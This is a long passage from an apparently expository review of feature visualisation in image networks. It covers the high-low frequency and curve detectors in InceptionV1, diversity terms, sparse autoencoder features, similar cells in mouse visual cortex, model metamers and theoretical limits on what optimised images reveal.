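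Unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 shows why adding a diversity term helps. The unit's ordinary optimised image contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so it looks like a detector for the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all have the texture of fur. The photographs that excite the unit are broadly consistent with this, and include one of a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur.

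Unit 55 in mixed4e, mentioned earlier, responds to cats, foxes and cars. Its varied images showed all three, with no obvious feature in common, so no single picture, however natural-looking, could represent the unit properly.

The diversity term can also mislead. According to *Feature Visualization*, it can add unrelated details such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. The absence of a detail is therefore more informative than its presence, because if the unit still responds strongly to an image without eyes, eyes are not necessary for a strong response.

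In 2025, Görgün and colleagues separated such mixtures by sorting the image patches that most strongly activate a unit into groups and making an image for each group. One channel of ResNet50 responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and another to both mattresses and racing cars. This variety comes from the photographs, whereas the diversity term can in principle find a pattern that no photograph contains.

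### Which patterns survive

Fine speckle is the least stable of the motifs. Blurring, applying random transformations and optimising Fourier coefficients all reduce it, although it reappears in Fourier-based images of some deeper networks. A unit may still respond to the speckle that these methods remove, since FlexiViT's class scores were almost four times as high without the transformations.

Waves often remain when the optimiser blurs the image or works on Fourier coefficients, but both methods favour long-period waves. A long-period wave is therefore expected from the optimisation itself, and its period is poor evidence of what the unit prefers. MACO rules out a single-frequency wave that fills the whole image, and VITAL allows one only if the reference photographs contain similar patterns, so the loss of such a wave under either method is weak evidence about the filter.

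Sharp lines are more informative because most of these constraints suppress them. If a thin line persists even though the program blurs the image every few steps, the gradient must keep restoring it. The same is true of a patch of fine stripes that remains under a strong penalty on high frequencies. A pattern's survival is therefore stronger evidence when the constraint suppresses that pattern than when it favours it.

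When the optimiser uses a learned prior or reference photographs, even a sharp pattern may come from those rather than from the filter. The VITAL images for units that matter to the "zebra" class show stripes, but so do the reference patches. There is stronger evidence that the fur in unit 143's images reflects the unit itself, because the fur remained when the diversity term pushed the images to differ from one another.

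If a pattern survives a change to the optimiser, that rules out only the changed setting as its cause. The strides and pooling were the same each time, so the pattern may still come from the architecture. Most of the comparisons also use the same objective, and maximising a whole channel repeats a pattern across the image with or without a blur. A better test of a wave would be to optimise the same unit at a single position twice, once with Fourier factors that favour low frequencies and once with factors that favour high ones. If the stripes had the same period in both images, that period would more likely come from the network than from the Fourier factors.

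## Units whose patterns were checked by other means

A pattern can appear with every optimiser and still be misleading, because every optimised image is an extreme input. For a few units, researchers treated the pattern as a hypothesis and tested it without gradient ascent. Most of this work concerns InceptionV1 and appeared in 2020 and 2021 in the Circuits articles of the online journal Distill.

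In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe several ways to check what a unit detects. They look at the photographs that excite it most, test it on drawn images, and rotate photographs to find the angle at which it stops responding. They also read the weights that build the unit and those that carry its output to later layers. They then set the weights of a small network by hand, following their explanation of the unit, and check whether the result behaves like the original.

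### High-low frequency detectors

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a have optimised images that are finely textured on one side and smooth on the other, and they differ mainly in the direction of the boundary. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues first used the diversity term to make varied images of one unit, and every image kept the contrast between fine and coarse.

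In photographs, unit 136 responded strongly to the metal lattice of a microphone, the small head feathers of a hummingbird and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Many such photographs show a textured object in front of a blurred background. But the unit also responded to the text of a watermark and to the place where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. It therefore responds to a change in frequency even where there is no object boundary.

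Photographs differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied only the rotation of the whole image and the ratio between the two frequencies, then plotted the response. A plot of response against one property of the input is called a tuning curve and is a standard tool in neuroscience. Each unit responded only within a limited range of directions, and together the units covered the full circle.

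The weights show how this happens. All the detectors get their strongest inputs from the same two groups of units in conv2d2, the previous layer. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. A detector that responds to fine texture on the left has positive weights for the fine group on the left and negative weights for it on the right. The signs are reversed for the coarse group.

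In a simplified version, let H be the amount of fine texture in one half of the image and L the amount of coarse texture. The response before the ReLU is

a = (H − L) on the left + (L − H) on the right.

If the left half is purely fine and the right half purely coarse, a = 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the halves gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A grating has the same frequency on both sides, so it gives 0 whether it is fine or coarse.

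To check that the two groups were real, Schubert and colleagues factorised the weights, approximating a large table of numbers with a few repeated patterns. They found two patterns, each combining a list of conv2d2 units with a map of where those units excite or inhibit. They then calculated how each list responds to striped images with a single frequency, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. One list responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the direction of the stripes mattered little.

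InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels between these two layers, which could by itself make the weights factorise neatly. However, the researchers recovered similar patterns from networks without that reduction. They also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places contained a few candidates too.

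These findings make it unlikely that the fine texture in the optimised images comes from strides or pooling. A grid caused by a stride would cover both halves of the image, but with these weights, fine texture raises the unit's activation on one side and lowers it on the other.

The colours are less informative. The fine side of the optimised images contains only greens and magentas. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the fine-texture inputs also respond slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be the reason. If so, the colours raise the activation but are unrelated to the contrast in frequency.

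### A possible use in finding object boundaries

A camera often blurs whatever lies behind its subject, so a change from fine to coarse detail is a clue that an object ends there. Schubert and colleagues looked for units that use this clue in the next layer, mixed3b. They ranked the layer's units by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries of some kind. Others respond to textures or to shapes such as bumps and hourglasses.

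Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights from detectors with the fine side on the left and from detectors with the fine side on the right. In the simplified version above, adding the outputs of the two opposite detectors gives 2 whichever side is fine, and 0 if the texture is the same throughout. The unit also receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and units that respond to the ends of lines, so a change in frequency is only one of its cues. In unit 314, negative weights lower the response if a boundary appears where the object should continue.

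This evidence shows that the boundary units are wired to use the frequency contrast, but not how much they rely on it in photographs, where edges and colour changes usually occur at the same places. A researcher could measure this by switching off the fifteen detectors and recording how far the boundary units' responses fall.

### Telling a line from an edge or a grating

An optimised image full of parallel lines could come from a unit that detects edges, single lines or gratings. Testing the unit on drawn images can show which one it detects. The table shows three invented filters, each five pixels wide, and their responses to three rows of pixels in which 1 is bright and 0 is dark.

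| Row of pixels | Edge filter (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1) | Line filter (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1) | Grating filter (1, −2, 2, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single line: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallel lines: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The line filter and the grating filter respond equally to a single line. Only the parallel lines distinguish them, by doubling the grating filter's response and cancelling the line filter's. Maximising a whole channel would tend to produce stripes for all three filters, because each filter's weights add up to zero.

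*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* defines the line detectors in conv2d2 as units that respond more strongly to a single longer line than to a Gabor pattern. According to *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a line or curve unit has to distinguish a strong line from a repeating texture, and it seems to do so through weak negative weights for parallel lines on either side. The invented line filter works the same way.

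The boundaries between these types are not sharp. The line and curve units in conv2d2 still respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern, such as a small curve that touches the preferred line. The researchers looked at many of these units only briefly, but they spent months studying the curve detectors.

### Curve detectors

The optimised images for ten units in mixed3b show a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels. When Cammarata and colleagues added the diversity term, every image still showed a curve.

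One unit, number 379, was tested on photographs. It responds in only 11% of cases, and strong responses are rare. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves in the expected direction, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different direction, and images with no curve. The groups matched different levels of activation well. Nearly all the strongest responses came from curves, while weak responses came from a mixture of images.

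Because weak responses are so much more common, the result depends on whether one counts responses or adds up their sizes. If a unit gives 90 responses of size 1 and ten of size 9, the weak responses outnumber the strong ones nine to one, but each group adds up to 90. Cammarata and colleagues weighted responses by size and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They think labelling errors explain part of the remainder, because many images labelled as having no curve contained faint ones.

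The researchers found those faint curves by attribution. Before the ReLU, the response of unit 379 is a sum of mixed3a activations times weights, so each product is one input's contribution. They then made an optimised image for the inputs that contributed most. This image shows which parts of a photograph mattered, but it is itself a feature visualisation, so it is not a fully independent check.

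Drawn curves provide a cleaner test. The researchers varied the direction and curvature, and the best drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Those drawings closely matched the optimised image in direction and curvature. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Straight edges in the right direction produced a partial response, as expected if a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. Angles did too, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner.

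However, the tuning was not smooth, and barely visible changes in direction or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. *Curve Detectors* reports the same sensitivity in units as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1. A unit can therefore detect curves in general and still be sensitive to small details that have little to do with curves.

The researchers also rotated photographs that strongly excited one unit. As that unit's response faded, the unit for the next direction began to respond. The ten units left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of directions. Units that respond to two curves at once partly fill these gaps.

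*Curve Circuits* (2021) built curve units by choosing all the weights by hand. These units responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and directions much as the units in InceptionV1 do. The proposed mechanism is therefore enough to produce the measured tuning, although the original network also has many small weights whose role nobody has explained.

In the optimised images, short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this combing, and it remains unexplained. It also occurs in line units and in networks trained on photographs of places. Perhaps the network learned it from wheel spokes and the marks around clock faces, or uses it to detect fur. It could also be a side effect of how the network suppresses its response to repeated parallel lines. The researchers did not favour any of these explanations. The teeth do raise the activation,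 but that alone doesn't show whether combing is a learned pattern or a by-product of the wiring.

### Changes that leave the response the same

Tuning curves test properties that the researcher has thought of in advance. In 2018, Cadena, Weis and colleagues looked for changes that a unit tolerates without specifying those changes beforehand (*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*). They started from the difference between simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. Both respond to stripes of a particular direction and width, but only a simple cell needs the light stripes to fall in the right place.

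If φ is the phase of the stripes, a simple cell responds roughly as cos φ, with negative values set to zero. The standard model of a complex cell adds the squares of two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, which gives

cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

at every phase. Real units are less exact. Suppose the second filter is slightly weaker and the response is cos²φ + 0.9 sin²φ. Every phase now gives at least 90% of the maximum, but gradient ascent still moves towards φ = 0 or 180 degrees. The optimised image shows stripes in a definite position, although the position hardly matters to the unit.

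Cadena and colleagues found this in a simulated complex cell whose response never fell below 80% of its maximum. Four of six runs from random noise ended at the same image. The researchers then optimised a batch of images together and added a reward for the smallest distance between any two of them:

L = Σ yi + α Σ log P(xi) + λ · min d(xi, xj).

Here yi is the unit's response to image xi, P is the image's probability under a model of natural images, and d measures how differently the preceding layer responds to two images. Rewarding the smallest distance is more useful than rewarding the average, because it spreads the phases evenly around the cycle. With the average, half the images could gather at one phase and half at the opposite phase. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* ignores position, so it gives little reward for moving the stripes.

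The team applied the method to VGG-19 and allowed the average activation to fall by at most 10%. In layer conv3_1, the smallest distance within a batch grew 2 to 100 times larger, depending on the unit. Units in a network with the same design but random weights tolerated much less variation, so training must have produced most of the tolerance.

Some units in VGG-19 responded to a texture regardless of its position. One, for example, responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the grid's position and orientation. To measure this, Cadena and colleagues made a texture twice as wide as the unit's receptive field and compared the unit's average response to crops of this texture with its response to the individually optimised images. The two responses were similar for texture units, but the crops produced much weaker responses in shape units, such as one that responds to a circle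 in the lower half of its receptive field.

The large texture resembles an image made by maximising a whole channel, and it can hide what a unit detects. For one unit, an image optimised at a single position showed part of a circle with rays leading away from it, while the large texture showed only a field of short edges. A reader who saw only the texture would probably conclude that the unit detects edges.

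ResNet50, by contrast, had hardly any units in its early layers that responded similarly when the phase changed, although it was trained on the same task with the same photographs. A unit whose optimised image shows stripes may therefore respond to stripes at any phase in one network but only at a particular phase in another. The simplest way to tell which is to shift the stripes and measure the unit's response.

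### What the causal-link argument establishes

The Circuits articles single out the optimised image among these tests. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that it establishes a causal link between the pattern and the unit's response, since gradient ascent starts from noise and changes each pixel only to make the unit respond more strongly. Olah and colleagues make the same argument for curves.

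Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly are of clocks, so photographs alone can't show whether it detects clocks or curves. Gradient ascent changes the input and measures the effect on the unit. It produces curves without clocks, so the unit can respond strongly without a clock.

The claim about every pixel is too strong, though. When the program adjusts Fourier coefficients, changing one coefficient changes the whole image. Regularisers also change pixels for reasons unrelated to the unit. Schubert and colleagues themselves note that some patterns along the boundary in their images probably lie outside the region that has much effect on the unit.

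The method proves that the complete image is enough to excite the unit. For a curve unit, that image includes the comb's teeth and the colours on either side of the curve, so attributing the response to the curve itself takes a further experiment, such as the test with plain drawn curves.

A unit that responds strongly to one pattern may also respond strongly to others. Olah and colleagues accept that their seven arguments together don't rule out some rare second pattern that excites the curve units. They consider the combined evidence comparable to what neuroscientists accept for cells in the brain.

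The largest gap is between what can excite a unit and what usually does. Cammarata and colleagues warn that a unit might respond to one kind of pattern at its maximum and to a very different one at the lower activations that photographs produce, and they see no substitute for looking at its responses to photographs. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compares an optimised image to a variable name in a computer program, a label that helps people remember what a unit seems to do without describing all of its behaviour.

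### Learned directions in place of single units

All these tests assume that a single unit is the right thing to explain, but a network can spread one pattern over several units or use one unit for several patterns. Suppose a curve of strength 1 adds (0.8, 0.6) to the pre-ReLU values of two units, and a patch of fur of strength 1 adds (0.6, −0.8). An optimised image for the first unit may then mix curves and fur, because both raise its response. Projecting the two values onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 for a curve of strength 5, and 0 for fur of any strength.

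A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions from the activations alone. In one common version, it computes a long list of candidate features z from the layer's activations x, keeps only the k largest and rebuilds the activations from them:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

Training adjusts the weight tables E and D and the constant b so that x̂ is close to x. Because only k features can be active at once, each feature tends to represent something more specific than a single unit does.

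*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used this method to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps among the known ones, and to split some units with mixed meanings into clearer features. Earlier work had therefore found certain curve directions missing partly because it counted single units. The curve detectors themselves were still found with a different method, which somewhat supports the original reading of their optimised images.

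*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends this to a different architecture. The researchers labelled 6,600 features from three models by hand. They displayed the photographs that activated each feature most, rather than optimised images, and marked the patch with the strongest response, which made even the early features readable. In a blind comparison of 640 displays per layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than single units.

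One early feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch rather than falling across several. The model learned this feature in training, but the patch grid determines where it can detect the corner, so a pattern can depend on both training and architecture. In the second layer, the researchers found curve features and measured their tuning. Each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles, like the curve units in InceptionV1.

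In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) also tested whether the network uses the features that people interpret. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooling layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier. For one feature, gradient ascent turned noise into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. A map of the image regions that activate the feature also highlighted the ball in a photograph.

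He then changed the classifier's final weights. To suppress a feature, he multiplied every weight on activation j by max(0, 1 − α|cj|), where |cj| is the size of the feature's contribution to that activation and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 2, a weight with |cj| = 0.3 keeps 40% of its value, and one with |cj| = 0.6 drops to zero. Suppressing a feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes.

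Unlike an optimised image or a tuning curve, such edits show that the classifier depends on the feature, but they do not show which visual property activates it. Suppressing the church feature would have the same effect whether it responded to steeples or to the texture of stone. Flovik also worked on the last layer before classification, where features represent whole objects, so his results do not directly test the waves and lines of early layers.

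### Similar cells in mouse visual cortex

If high-low frequency detectors help to find object boundaries, animals might have something similar. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found cells in mice that resemble these detectors, as reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. Their method was close to feature visualisation, except that they could show the synthetic images to a living animal.

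Researchers showed a mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in its primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the networks to make one image with the highest predicted response and 20 others that differed from each other as much as possible while reaching at least 85% of that predicted response. The next day, they showed the mouse these images and recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than predicted.

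Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. The images always showed the same pattern in one part and different sections of a single texture in the other. To test this, the researchers built new images from a fixed part and random crops of a texture. In living mice, these produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely from random crops of a texture produced only 31%. Both parts contributed to the response, since removing the fixed part from the best image cut the response to 74% and removing the textured part cut it to 33%.

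The two parts also differed in spatial frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, the movable part had the higher median frequency in 77% of neurons and the lower in 5%. To see whether this difference could help neurons detect boundaries, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds with known outlines and replaced the bird and the background with gratings. They looked for the crop that excited each model neuron most.

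| Content of the strongest crop | Share of mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary where only the frequency changes | 39.2% |
| Boundary where only the direction of the stripes changes | 21.6% |
| Boundary where both change | 38.3% |
| No boundary | 0.9% |

By contrast, 83% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells responded most strongly to a single grating.

The researchers point out the parallel with high-low frequency detectors, which makes the pattern in InceptionV1 seem less peculiar to that network. But the match is only partial, because the coarse side of a high-low frequency detector draws on units for coarse texture in general, while the matching part of a mouse neuron's receptive field needs one particular pattern. The researchers tested the two-part images in living mice but ran the grating experiment only in the model, so the evidence from the gratings is weaker.

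In the mouse data, only 0.006% of more than 41 million crops of natural images reached 85% of a neuron's best predicted response, and those few looked much like the synthetic images. The optimised pattern does occur in nature, but at full strength it is too rare to be a usual cause of these neurons' responses.

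## Comparisons with natural images, and what a maximum can prove

An optimised image may be more extreme than any photograph and still excite a unit through the same earlier units as photographs do, only more strongly. In that case, its waves and lines exaggerate something the unit uses. If the image excites the unit through different earlier units, its patterns may reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs.

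### How much stronger optimised images are

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model that predicts human brain activity. An optimised image raised the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The comparison used only one portrait, and the responses were predicted, not measured in a brain.

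Arithmetic explains part of the gap in response between optimised images and photographs. A 7×7 filter for colour images has 147 weights. Suppose every weight and every pixel value is either 1 or −1. An image that matches the sign of every weight gives a response of 147. In an image with random signs, most of the products cancel, and the response is typically about √147, or 12. Learned filters match photographs better than they match random images, but a photograph is still unlikely to match every weight. With 10,000 weights, the two responses would be 10,000 and about 100, so the gap can grow with the size of the receptive field.

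The gap also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues found that it was smaller for an adversarially trained ResNet50 than for an ordinary one. For some units in the adversarially trained network, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the optimised images, so gradient ascent had not found the strongest input for those units.

### Following an image through InceptionV1

A large activation does not show which route an image took through the network. To trace the route, Geirhos and colleagues studied the class outputs of InceptionV1, because it is clear what each of these units should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the method of *Feature Visualization*. They fed these images into the network and compared the activations in 138 layers and sub-layers with those from photographs.

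In each layer they measured the similarity s between photographs of the same class, the similarity d between photographs of different classes, and the similarity v between a class's optimised images and its photographs. The score for the layer is

(v − d) / (s − d).

A score of 1 means that the optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if s = 0.30, d = 0.20 and v = 0.21, the score is 0.1.

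The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose a photograph produces activations of 5, 1, 0 and 2 in four units. An optimised image that produces 50, 3, 1 and 8 puts the units in the same order, so the correlation is 1 although the activations are much larger. An image that produces 1, 8, 3 and 50 puts them in a different order, and its correlation with the photograph is −0.2.

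The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Some rise at the end is unavoidable, because gradient ascent maximises a number that the network computes directly from its last layers. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can still arise through different paths in the network.

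The researchers accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. But they expected a match in the middle layers, which respond to textures and parts of objects, and found none. The waves and speckle in a class image are therefore a poor guide to the edges and textures that the network detects in photographs of that class.

Geirhos and colleagues tested two other collections of photographs to check whether any unfamiliar input would fail this test. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15% accuracy. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar objects are therefore not enough to explain the result.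 However, NINCO's pictures still have the balance of coarse and fine detail that is usual in photographs. A stricter control would use photographs altered to have the same frequencies as the optimised images.

The score is also unstable where s and d are close together. If s = 0.22 and d = 0.20, for example, a change of 0.01 in v moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over seven layers. The comparison is also made value by value, over 802,816 values in the largest layer, so an image with the right features in unusual places, or repeated from edge to edge, can score low. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

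No one seems to have published a rerun of the layer-by-layer test on newer networks. In 2025, Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison in the last layer of ResNet50 before the class scores, drawing a two-dimensional map of its activations for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the Fourier-based images for all five breeds fell on a single point away from every photograph. So even a late layer of that network responded quite differently to optimised images and photographs. The map was made with t-SNE, which keeps similar items close together but does not preserve larger distances, so it cannot show how far the point really was from the photographs.

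VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct clusters, partly because its loss favours that result. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, although it was hard to recognise a dog in them.

The starting image may also matter. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and strengthens whatever in it excites the chosen feature. It reports that, with the right combination of parameterisation, random transformations and regularisers, the network processes the resulting images along the same route as natural ones. The failure that Geirhos and colleagues found may therefore come from starting with noise more than from gradient ascent in general.

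Passing the test would not prove that an image is a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Images that match a photograph's activations

Optimised images might look strange simply because they activate a unit more strongly than photographs do. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) avoided this by making images whose activations match those of a photograph instead of exceeding them. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

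Metamers exist because networks discard information. The unit a = x1 − x3 from the earlier three-pixel example has an activation of 0.4 for both (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0.5). If a later layer receives only this number, it cannot distinguish the two images.

To make a metamer, the program starts from noise and changes the pixels until the activations at a chosen stage of the network are close to those from a photograph. Feather and colleagues used no regulariser, because favouring natural-looking images would hide differences that barely affect the activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than chance on three measures and the network assigned both images to the same class.

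People then sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories, where chance accuracy was 6.25%. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and was near chance for the latest ones, although the networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late metamers looked like noise.

An image can therefore look unnatural without producing extreme activations. Each unit at the matched stage responds to the noise-like metamer about as strongly as it does to the photograph. At that stage, a metamer would score above 1 on the similarity test, because it matches its photograph more closely than another photograph of the same class would. Its activations at earlier stages generally differ from the photograph's, even though they lead to nearly the same activations at the matched stage.

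Feather and colleagues also changed the networks and the optimiser to see what makes metamers recognisable.

| Change | Effect on recognition by people |
|---|---|
| Training without class labels | Still near chance at the final stages |
| Training on images with altered textures | No clear improvement |
| Adversarial training | Better, but late stages remain below photographs |
| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable benefit |
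| Blurring before the network discards pixels | Much better at intermediate stages, little change at the last |
| A smoothness penalty on the image | Better, but less so than with adversarial training |

Feather and colleagues' work on blurring is relevant to fine texture. They added blurs to AlexNet, on the same principle as Zhang's networks, and compared it with a version that has fixed Gabor filters in its first block. The two networks resisted adversarial examples about equally well, but the blurred one had much more recognisable metamers. This suggests that aliasing causes some of the unnatural patterns at intermediate stages, although metamers are not the same as images that maximise one unit. Blurring had only a small effect at the last stages, so the patterns there probably have another cause.

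The smoothness penalty, a total variation term, improved the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet, but they remained far less recognisable than photographs. So the noise-like texture does not simply cover a clear object that a penalty can reveal.

Many of the ignored differences were specific to one network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) used this by matching a photograph's activations in several networks, switching between networks every few steps. It confirms that late metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, and reports that metamers for groups of convolutional networks can look natural.

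A different search can also find clearer images for a single network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for images that a network treats as equivalent but that differ as much as possible from the original. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images much more often than they recognised metamers. The noise-like metamers therefore show that the images a network treats as equivalent include some that people cannot recognise, but not that such images are typical.

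### What a minimum and a maximum determine

Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could predict a unit's response to a third image from the two images that excite the unit most and least, supposing gradient ascent and descent could find both perfectly.

A unit can be treated as a function f whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. The visualisation gives the minimum fmin, the maximum fmax, and the inputs xmin and xmax where they occur. A decoder is any rule that uses these four facts to predict f(x) for every x. Its error is the largest difference between the predicted and true values over all inputs.

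A decoder that always predicts the value halfway between fmin and fmax has an error of at most (fmax − fmin)/2, because no response lies outside this range (Proposition 1). This decoder needs no insight, so a useful one has to beat that bound.

The functions x and x²⁰ show why that is hard. On the interval from 0 to 1, both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.8, however, the first function is 0.8 and the second is about 0.01. A decoder receives the same four facts about both functions, so it must predict the same value at 0.8 for both, and that value will be wrong by at least 0.39 for one of them.

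Theorem 1 uses a more extreme pair. When the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1, the functions are

f1(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f2(x) = min(1, 2x).

The function f1 stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while f2 rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, f1 is 0 and f2 is 1, so any decoder has an error of at least 0.5 for one of them. Always predicting the halfway value has a maximum error of 0.5, which is the lowest any decoder can guarantee.

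The flat stretches give f1 many minima and f2 many maxima, but the argument doesn't depend on this. The functions x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰ each have a single minimum and a single maximum, and at x = 0.5 they are within a millionth of 0 and 1 respectively.

Theorem 1 extends the argument to any maximum and minimum and to several classes of functions, including neural networks. For every decoder and every function f in such a class, the class contains a function f′ with the same visualisation for which the decoder's error is at least half the range. Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, predicting only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The pair above shows that no decoder can do this reliably either, because at x = 0.5 the correct answer is "minimum" for f1 and "maximum" for f2.

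### When extra knowledge helps

A researcher may know something about a unit besides its extremes. The table lists what Geirhos and colleagues proved for different kinds of knowledge. "No" means the visualisation cannot guarantee a good prediction, though a particular prediction may still be right.

| What one knows about the function | Predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
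|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises average error on some data | No | No |
| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
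| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness can help because it prevents sudden changes between the extremes. If a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and its steepness never exceeds 1, it must be the straight line f(x) = x. If the limit is 2, both f1 and f2 are possible again and the guarantee no longer holds. Adversarially robust networks tend to be less steep, which is a possible reason why their optimised images might be more reliable.

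Knowing that a function is convex only halves the guaranteed minimum error. The functions x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex and have the same extremes. At x = 0.5 their values are 0.5 and 0, so every decoder has an error of at least 0.25 for one of them.

The result for weighted sums may be surprising, since a single filter before its ReLU is exactly such a function. Take two filters on a pair of pixels:

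f1 = 0.9x1 − 0.1x2 + 0.1 and f2 = 0.1x1 − 0.9x2 + 0.9.

If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, both filters, f1 and f2, respond most strongly to the image (1, 0), with a response of 1, and least strongly to (0, 1), with a response of 0. But the image (1, 1) gives 0.9 for f1 and 0.1 for f2. With clipped pixels, the optimised image therefore shows only the sign of each weight, not which pixel matters more.

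The two filters would produce different pictures if the image had a fixed norm instead of fixed limits on each pixel, because the strongest image would then be proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a regulariser could make weighted sums predictable for this reason. The impossibility result for single filters therefore depends on how the researcher limits the pixels.

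### From worst cases to trained units

The theorems prove that misleading functions exist, but they don't show how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple. In the one-input example, a network with a single ReLU can compute either f1 or f2. These two functions differ by 0.5 on average over the whole interval, so any decoder has an average error of at least 0.25 for one of them.

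However, the row for networks that minimise average error allows any data. For each function, the proof constructs a dataset for which that function is the best possible fit. It does not cover learning from photographs, which may make some functions far more likely than others. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem. A reader's guesses about trained units could therefore be mostly right, but the optimised image alone cannot show which units are the exceptions.

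They tested one prediction of the theory, that units whose responses are closer to linear should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started gradient ascent from photographs that excited the unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from step to step. They compared this with existing data on how well people could predict each unit's responses. Less turning in the first few steps correlated with better predictions (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the predictions (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

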